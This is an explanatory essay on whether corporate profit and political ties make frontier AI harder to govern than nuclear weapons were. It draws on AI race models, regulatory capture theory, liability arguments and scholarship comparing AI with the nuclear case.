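# Do corporate profit and political ties make AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons were?

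## The claim and what it compares

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, public agencies and international agreements that societies use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Writers often look to nuclear weapons for a precedent because governments have spent eighty years trying to restrain them. But states built nuclear weapons and kept them, while companies build the most capable AI and sell access to it around the world. Some of the officials who make AI policy also have money in the industry.

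The claim is that corporate profit and political ties make AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons were. It rests on two premises. The first is that AI companies earn more by moving fast, while the state bodies that made nuclear weapons had nothing to sell. (Private contractors did much of the nuclear work, but the government was their only customer for bombs.) The second is that the officials who could restrain AI companies own stakes in the industry or depend on its money.

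Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads without a profit motive. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to money. For example, Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out that governments negotiated the creation of the main nuclear watchdog while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still fresh, and that AI has produced no comparable shock.

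### Who makes the claim

The former White House official Ben Rhodes (2026) stated the first two steps forcefully in September, in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*. He writes that AI companies say only government can slow them down, while the government leaves the pace to the market, and that both cite a race with China. In such a race, each developer gains by moving before its rivals, and so is tempted to spend less on safety. Rhodes thinks the helplessness is an illusion, and that companies carry on because of a coming share sale, a competitor's progress, or "whatever rationalization carries the day". His main political example is David Sacks, who has been President Trump's "AI czar" and a prolific AI investor at the same time. Rhodes also describes Trump phoning a technology conference to assure the audience that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

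These episodes show that the administration's policy aligns with the industry's interests, but not that one caused the other. Someone who thinks AI will do great good, for example, may both buy AI shares and oppose regulation because of that belief.

Others compare AI with weapons directly. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) writes that "the oligarchs have a weapon of mass destruction" and wants the state to seize the companies, which would put AI under state ownership, as nuclear weapons have always been. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison had already contrasted state-built bombs with company-built AI in 2023. A speaker in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* makes a milder complaint, saying that realities, mostly competitive and financial, have overtaken one laboratory leader's hopes for safe development. The same exchange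 includes the equally important point that the race would go on without that leader if he resigned to become a professor.

Not everyone accepts that profit drives the race. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Hochberg (2026) attribute the surge of investment to the power that AI could give states, above all the United States and China. If they are right, removing shareholders would change little. Writers also disagree about whether the nuclear comparison is useful. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, while the conservative columnist Rob Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, thinks the lessons of nuclear policy apply to AI.

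### What "govern" means

Much of the disagreement comes from treating control as one task, when it involves at least three: making domestic developers work safely, limiting the spread of the technology, and reaching agreements between rival states. Nuclear policy had measures for each. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists systems governing the design, production, testing and use of weapons; the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls; and the US-Soviet arms treaties with their means of verification.

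Profit could affect each task differently. The claim looks most plausible for safety at home, since a company bears the cost of a delay and the public gets most of the benefit. Commercial motives can both help and hinder efforts to limit spread. A company guards its best model from thieves and rivals because the model is valuable, but a chip maker would like to sell to as many countries as possible. Agreements between rivals are up to governments, which deeply distrusted each other during the Cold War for reasons other than profit. Companies can still lobby against a treaty, or refuse inspectors on the ground that they would see trade secrets.

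The record of governing nuclear weapons is also weaker than people sometimes assume. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* credits the nuclear order with limited proliferation, no direct wars between nuclear powers, and no detonations since 1945 apart from tests. The claim about wars is too generous, because India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Nine states now have such weapons. The question therefore compares AI with a problem that governments only partly solved, over decades and with some luck.

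### What a bomb needs and what a frontier model needs

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a weapons programme typically raises that share to around 90% by spinning uranium gas through thousands of linked centrifuges. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a separate chemical plant must then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough to make a bomb. Producing that much takes large plants and years of work, and so far only states have built a bomb.

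Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They need very large numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors on which large models are trained and run, and data centres to house, power and cool them. They also need a fairly small group of highly skilled staff, and enough capital to cover their costs until revenue from customers does. During training, the chips run for weeks or months, adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. The result is a file containing those numbers. Unlike a warhead, the file can be copied for almost nothing, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

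Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. A Just Security article notes that regulating them is appealing because they are physical objects that inspectors can examine. But the article questions the wider analogy, because nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, whereas "AI" covers a vast range of uses, and weapons made with it may not be expensive or hard to hide. AI chips are also among the most profitable goods on earth, while weapons-grade uranium has almost no ordinary buyers. Rhodes puts the value of Nvidia, the leading chip designer, at well over $5 trillion.

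Companies came to dominate because of these costs. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine learning models, according to Just Security; by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. That sum now seems small compared with what companies spend on AI.

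### The size and ownership of the companies

Anthropic completed its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. By comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

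The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). By December 1 the shares had passed $110 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*), which by the same calculation makes the company worth nearly $2 trillion. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns Elon Musk's AI business, had gone public in June at a value of $1.77 trillion.

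OpenAI is still private. It was valued at $852 billion in March and filed to go public in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), but The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing this year. The company now plans to list in 2027. It raised $122 billion in March and a further $11 billion in November, the latter at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation about 26%. The new funding has probably reduced both stakes.

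Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind and also has a large stake in Anthropic, a competitor. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) found from the prospectus that Google held 13.4% of Anthropic after the IPO and Amazon held 14.6%. Together, these stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Google and Amazon also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee, and sell competing models.

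None of that stock carries a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, reports that its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' returns against the interests of those it affects and a stated public purpose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a less favorable view of this structure because, in his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

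Outside investors have a great deal of money in Anthropic but little power to direct it. The company's bills can still put it under pressure to grow. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least about $121 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments in July, by Deutscher's account. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes. At those rates, the commitments equal about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue and more than sixteen of OpenAI's. The companies made these commitments because they expect to grow very quickly. A long pause would stop the growth but not the payments, which is the first step of the claim in its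 most concrete form.

### Four kinds of political tie

"Political ties" is as loose a phrase as "govern". The most familiar kind is an official's own investments. These can create a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could affect a public decision, whether or not it does. Sacks is one case, and the president is another. *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Washington Post, which describes the Trump family business as increasingly intertwined with the AI boom.

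Political spending by companies works differently, because the official doesn't have to own anything. Companies pay lobbyists, and they or their executives fund campaigns and super PACs. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A politician who hopes for that money, or fears it going to an opponent, has a reason to listen. Donors also like to back people who already share their views, so the agreement can come before the money.

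Another tie is the movement of staff between government and industry, which can weaken control or improve it. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may go easy on it, and a recruit from industry may bring the industry's assumptions into government. But a government that hired nobody with experience of frontier models would have trouble testing one.

The last kind is government favour or hostility toward particular companies. In February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company has since told investors in its IPO filing that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic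 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This doesn't fit well with regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's, because the state was putting pressure on the company. Such pressure could still weaken control if other companies learned that caution loses them government business.

A state can also use its power over companies to discipline them. China broke up or cut down several of its technology giants between 2020 and 2023, and Just Security notes that the campaign wiped trillions of dollars off their share value, a loss that Washington or Brussels might not accept. So private ownership alone doesn't prevent a government from disciplining a company, but political ties affect whether the government is willing to accept the losses.

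Several kinds of evidence can test parts of the claim. Economic theory can show when a profit motive should lead developers to cut corners, under assumptions that may not fit the real companies. Scholarly comparisons of the two technologies help identify other differences whose effects might otherwise be blamed on profit. Nuclear history can test the idea that the bomb's makers were free of commercial and political interests. Comparing reactor exports with AI chip exports holds the profit motive roughly steady while the technology changes, because sellers stood to gain from both. Financial disclosures show who owns what, but not why an official made a decision. Studies of lobbying and election money can estimate how often such influence changes policy in general. The history of a single bill can show who asked for a change and who made it, though one bill may not be typical. The companies'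 conduct matters most when safety costs them money, because promises are easy to make when it doesn't.

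## Why profit and political ties might weaken control, in theory

### The race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how competition could make AI developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

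Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity toward the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Each team's skill is drawn at random from a range whose upper limit is µ. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race, and skimping on safety gains little.

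If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, they all settle on the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

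A narrow lead is dangerous too. If the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. At 0.3, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to zero to overtake, and disaster would be certain if it won. With µ still at 1, the chance of disaster averaged over all possible leads is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, which is worse than when the teams knew nothing.

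Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities is dangerous, which would count against rules that make companies disclose their progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) weaken that conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut their precautions if they find they are close. On balance, risk was lower when everyone's capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own, unless even a small lead was likely to be decisive.

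Neither model includes shareholders, so profit can enter only through the stakes, above all through how much a developer loses when someone else gets there first. If the winner takes most of the market, a commercial race will be bitter. But companies can soften a defeat by owning part of a rival. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and would gain a good deal if Anthropic beat it. Companies can also merge, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of racers. Rival governments can't easily take a stake in each other's success. The model also leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Such hatred is easier to imagine between states than between companies.

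In another respect, the model overstates companies' incentive to be safe. In the model, every team suffers the full harm of a disaster, but a real company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people it harms. This gap is the main reason not to leave safety to the market.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states and finds that safety research can backfire. In an invented example, a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both rivals hold it back. Researchers then cut the risk to 15%, and both rivals decide to release it. The chance of a disaster has risen from zero to at least 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. It matters when developers are holding back because of the danger. If they would have released the system anyway, the research roughly halves the risk. Judging a company's safety work therefore requires knowing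 whether it brought the release forward, as well as how much the company spent on it.

Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. When the rivals are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A rival that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits instead.

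### A fine, and the officials who enforce it

A smaller example shows where political ties matter. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a model thoroughly before release or skip the tests. The numbers stand for whatever the developers value, such as profit, with A's result first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **A skips** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

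A gains 30 by skipping the tests, whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if B tests, and 40 instead of 10 if B skips. B is in the same position, so both skip and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out the harm that an untested model might do to other people.

A government can change the choice by raising the expected penalty for skipping above 30. A fine of 40 is enough if the authorities impose it on 90% of offenders, because the expected penalty is then 36. If they impose it on only 60%, the expected penalty falls to 24 and skipping is again more profitable. The break-even point is 75%.

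Political ties can lower the enforcement rate without any change in the law. A minister can cut the inspectors' budget, or an official who hopes for a job in the industry can let cases lapse. Legislators could respond with a larger fine, but it would have to exceed 50 at 60% enforcement and 100 at 30%.

Favouritism is even harder on a careful developer than general laxity. Suppose A still faces the 90% rate while B, which has political ties, faces 10%. A then does best by testing, and B by skipping the tests. A ends up with 10, while B gets 80 minus an average of 4 in fines.

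If B is instead in a country that A's government can't reach, enforcing the fine means that A tests and gets 10 while B gets 80. If the government doesn't enforce it, both skip testing and get 40 each. A government that cares about A's success, or about the military power that might come with it, therefore has a reason not to enforce the fine, even if none of its officials owns shares. The two developers can get 50 each only if both governments enforce testing, which neither wants to do alone. This is one way that rival states' failure to reach agreements can weaken safety at home, with or without a profit motive.

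### How industries get the rules they want

The example takes the rate of enforcement as given. Capture theorists try to explain what determines that rate and who wrote the rule. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the American system of quotas for importing oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. Stigler thought half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry as much, but that it didn't ask for cash because refiners would have had to share the subsidy with every newcomer to the business.

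Consumers put up with such arrangements because the gains are concentrated and the costs are scattered. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $10 each and earns five companies $200 million apiece. Nobody will hire a lobbyist over $10, but each company could spend millions and still come out ahead. An article in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that small groups organise more easily.

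Frontier AI companies are few and rich, so they fit this description well. The theory fits them less well in another respect, because Stigler expected industries to seek regulation, mainly to keep competitors out, while AI companies are usually accused of keeping it weak. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this corrosive capture and think it is probably now more common than the kind Stigler described.

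*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews theories of how industries exert influence, including through the revolving door between agencies and companies, lobbyists who persuade officials by supplying information, and outright pressure. All three could lower the percentage in the example above, though an official who acts on a lobbyist's information may sincerely believe the tests are unnecessary.

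Regulators' dependence on industry for information is a particular problem with AI, because companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) writes that agencies struggle to hire specialists, and that even outside specialists don't know how companies use their systems in practice or weigh one aim against another. Officials therefore turn to the leading companies, which have an interest in presenting their own habits as best practice. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) also writes that regulators find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise, and that this can happen without corruption.

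Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed through a bill to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson thinks the resulting definitions and exceptions favoured industry. He accepts that the law expanded users' rights, and he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith.

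In his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business can influence government without lobbying. A market economy leaves many decisions about jobs and investment to companies, and governments can encourage them to invest but can't simply order them to. Because voters punish governments for unemployment, officials look after the interests of business without being asked. A government that is counting on AI companies to keep spending on chips and data centres therefore has reason to regulate them lightly. Banning officials from owning AI shares would not remove that incentive. By contrast, the US government itself paid for weapons-grade uranium, so no investor could threaten to take the money elsewhere.

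### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists far too often see that an industry gained from a rule and conclude that it must have bought the rule. Any rule benefits someone, so the gain alone is not proof. They compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier, which is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

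On their definition, the turn toward industry must be consistent or repeated, and the industry must have intended it and acted to bring it about. To prove capture, an investigator has to do three things:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

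Under this test, showing that a rule pleases industry isn't enough. Industry might have gained by coincidence or because officials made a mistake, or the rule might have served the public and also suited companies.

The test can overturn well-known cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for the claim, often made, that this was the work of established broadcasters who wanted to keep out competitors. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers. They also describe work by Nolan McCarty showing that in a complex field, honest regulators may appear to favour industry simply because they need its expertise.

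By this standard, David Sacks's combination of AI investments and a White House post would be evidence of a possible motive. An investigator would still have to show that policy changed and that the industry caused the change. Showing that the industry caused it would be hard if the administration already favoured light regulation.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead people to miss some real cases of capture. The requirement would also exclude Lindblom's mechanism, which works without companies doing anything, though the public might lose just as much from it. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed, but Congress has passed little that bears directly on frontier AI. Someone who says that AI policy has drifted from the public interest must therefore usually defend their own account of what that interest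 is.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rule, or replacing both the rule and the agency. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If so, a testing law that AI companies had weakened could still be worth having.

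### Why companies may be easier to control than states

The opposing argument is that states race for security whether or not anyone profits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) attributes the likely intensification of the AI race to the wider strategic competition between the United States and China. If both countries took over their AI companies, the numbers in the table of tests and skipped tests might stay the same, with military advantage replacing profit. They could even get worse, because rival armies can't share a victory the way companies can share the gains of a market.

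Governments can also coerce companies in ways that they can't coerce powerful states. Stigler observed that the state doesn't share its power to coerce with even its mightiest citizens. A government can tax or fine a company, search its offices, and send its managers to prison. No court or police force can do that to the United States or China. States can also leave many of the agreements they sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A company can't withdraw from criminal law in this way. It could move abroad, but its data centres would be hard to relocate, and it would then be subject to another government's police.

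Ball argues that frontier AI is comparatively easy for regulators to see, because only a few companies build it. But a small group of companies can also organise a lobby more easily than a large one.

Capture theorists accept that the state can coerce companies. In Stigler's account, the state is worth influencing because it has that power. The argument about companies is therefore about whether officials will use the power they have, whereas nobody has such power over sovereign states. A profit motive could make developers more reckless and still leave them easier to control than governments, provided that the officials in charge want to control them. Political ties are central to the claim because they can affect whether officials want to.

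Courts, insurers and customers can punish carelessness even when regulators don't. In the example, skipping tests gains a developer 30. Suppose skipping leads to an accident one time in ten, and a court would then award 400 in damages. The expected cost of skipping is 40, which is more than the gain, so the developer tests even without a regulator. This is roughly Dickinson's reasoning when he argues that the ordinary law of negligence, fraud and contract can deal with AI better than new statutes can. An insurer that would have to pay the damages has a reason to insist on tests or to charge more to a developer that skips them. Customers may avoid an unreliable product.

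Each of these has a limit that matters most for the worst accidents. If the developer has only 200 to lose, it can't pay 400, so its expected cost falls to 20 and skipping becomes profitable again. Insurers need past losses to set a price, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Customers have less reason to pay for strangers' safety than for their own. Ball accepts that existing liability encourages care, but argues that punishing misuse afterwards won't be enough when an AI system might help criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a day. He proposes that private bodies certify developers under government oversight, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would replace one penalty with an inspection, so its value would depend on how strict the inspectors were. Certifiers competing for developers' business might be lenient, and Ball's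 proposal includes safeguards against this.

A powerful regulator also brings dangers. It could become a tool of the companies it regulates or of other interests. Ball expects lawyers, health care businesses, schools and media companies to press a central AI regulator to hold back products that threaten their work, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's output. Dickinson worries about selective enforcement. No agency can pursue every violation, and officials may choose which ones to pursue for political reasons. A government that can block dangerous models could also use that power against a company that has annoyed it. President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology makes that worry more concrete.

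Dickinson and Ball disagree about whether AI companies would use a regulator to shut out competitors. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board didn't allow a single new major airline in the three decades after its creation in 1938, and Dickinson expects large technology companies to obtain similar protection. Ball notes that the technology industry has seldom lobbied for such protection in recent decades. Dickinson goes further than his evidence when he writes that the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". In his own Californian example, industry weakened a law but the law still gave people new rights, which Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture.

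Several of these theories can be true at once. A race between states, for example, gives a company's lobbyists a better argument against regulation. They nevertheless lead to different expectations:

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial race | Companies cut testing when a rival is close behind or about to release | Companies test as much under pressure as without it |
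| Industry capture | Rules weaken after companies push for it, contrary to a stated public aim | Strict rules pass over industry's objections, or rules weaken for other reasons |
| Dependence on investment | Officials soften rules to protect investment, even without lobbying or shares of their own | Governments accept a loss of investment for the sake of safety |
| Security race | State projects cut corners much as companies do, and relax only when rival states do | State projects take far more care than companies in a similar race |
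| Companies are easier to compel | Companies obey binding laws more reliably than states keep agreements | Companies defy or escape laws that officials are trying to enforce |
| Liability, customers and insurers | Careless developers lose sales, pay more for insurance or pay damages | Careless developers do as well as careful ones |

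## How scholars compare AI with nuclear weapons

Nuclear history is an awkward test of these theories because AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways besides who builds it. Scholars have been cataloguing the differences for about a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", then followed up their references. The review included only works that were mainly about AI and used a nuclear case or theory to recommend something. These criteria favour writers who think the comparison is worth making, so the number of works doesn't measure how widely scholars accept it.

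Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some writers study the 1930s and 1940s to learn how societies first deal with a powerful invention. Others apply strategic ideas, such as deterrence, to the contest between the United States and China. A third area is international bodies and treaties, where writers often cite the IAEA as a model and often criticize it. The newest area is safety regulation within a country, and Hatz finds the writers on it fairly optimistic. They draw lessons from nuclear power stations, aviation, medicines and finance, where many operators work for profit. If regulators have made those industries reasonably safe, a profit motive alone doesn't make a dangerous technology impossible to govern.

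Hatz lists the dominance of private industry among five differences that writers raise repeatedly, but she doesn't count how many of the 43 works mention private ownership. The other four differences are that AI is software, that it advances unusually fast, that it is hard to monitor, and that the world doesn't agree about its dangers as it did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten differences, one of which is that the private sector leads. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, also lists ten in *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, and only one is directly about companies. These lists offer many rival explanations for why AI is hard to govern, but they don't assess how much each difference matters, and one could matter more than the other nine.

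Hatz mainly concludes that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Writers can adapt nuclear concepts such as deterrence to AI and draw warnings from the failures of nuclear strategy. The boldest nuclear proposals, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, make equally bold ideas for AI easier to discuss. Differences can also be informative, for instance when a method of inspection that works on uranium won't work on software. This is a good defence of borrowing ideas from nuclear history, but blaming profit for making AI harder to govern also requires separating the effect of ownership from the effects of everything else.

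### Where the writers disagree

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) describe three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The first is that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas companies lead that of AI. They write that these companies are in a "gladiatorial struggle" and that national interests are "certain to be underweighted" when the companies trade risks against rewards. The second is that inspectors could count nuclear weapons but can't easily observe AI, and the third is that AI develops too fast for lengthy negotiations.

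Kissinger and Allison, however, argue that proposals to pause or abolish AI won't work because of sovereignty rather than companies. They argue that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons despite American protection. Kissinger and Allison also seem to regard the commercial problem as manageable, since they propose a national commission that would recommend mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before release.

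Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), reject the nuclear model altogether. They describe the nonproliferation system as essentially a cartel of exporters, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but AI chips meet it poorly because smugglers move them, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a country that can't get the best model may do nearly as well with the next best.

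Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons mention profit mainly as a reason for companies to make their models widely available. This motive makes the spread of models much harder to control when a company publishes the model file, because anyone can then keep a copy. A company that sells access instead keeps the file on its own machines.

Afina and Lewis (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They argue that inspectors can detect a secret weapons programme from tiny traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, but software leaves nothing comparable. They suggest borrowing instead from the US Food and Drug Administration, which Horowitz and Kahn also recommend as a model. Both pairs would have governments treat AI companies somewhat like drug companies, which also profit from early approval.

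Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That claim is harder to make now. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations this year because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies often mislead, but finds it helpful to compare the American president with the heads of frontier AI companies. The president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, from anywhere on earth. The head of an AI company, such as Sam Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei, can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Gibbons accepts that this harm would be less direct, since it would come from people misusing the model after its release.

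Her comparison challenges the assumption that public control spreads power more widely, because the president can launch nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. Company chiefs have less freedom. The Cairo Review describes how the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. But the incentives are very different, because a company chief regularly faces release decisions and usually earns money by approving them, while a president has no such reason to launch a missile.

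### Differences that profit doesn't explain

The most obvious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the leading openly available models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Training also creates many copies of the model, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that a developer has deleted them all, whereas a government can let inspectors watch it dismantle a warhead.

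AI systems are also hard to inspect from outside. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up one type of missile but could keep another that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can distinguish AI systems this way. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

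A breakthrough in AI might leave no physical trace like the radioactive particles from a nuclear test, though even those were hard to interpret. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that American and British aircraft picked up such particles after the first Soviet test in 1949. Analysts disagreed about whether they came from a bomb, and President Truman seems to have doubted it for years, according to the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda's essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

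AI's many civilian uses also make it harder to govern. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two steps. Klyman and Piliero see no such dividing line between peaceful and harmful uses of AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) theorize that when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, states need closer monitoring to catch treaty violations. That monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to AI, whoever owns it.

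AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA's thresholds for uranium and plutonium rest on physics, so they stay useful for decades. Panda notes that an equivalent threshold for computing power is harder to set, because data and training methods matter too. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than 30 in two years.

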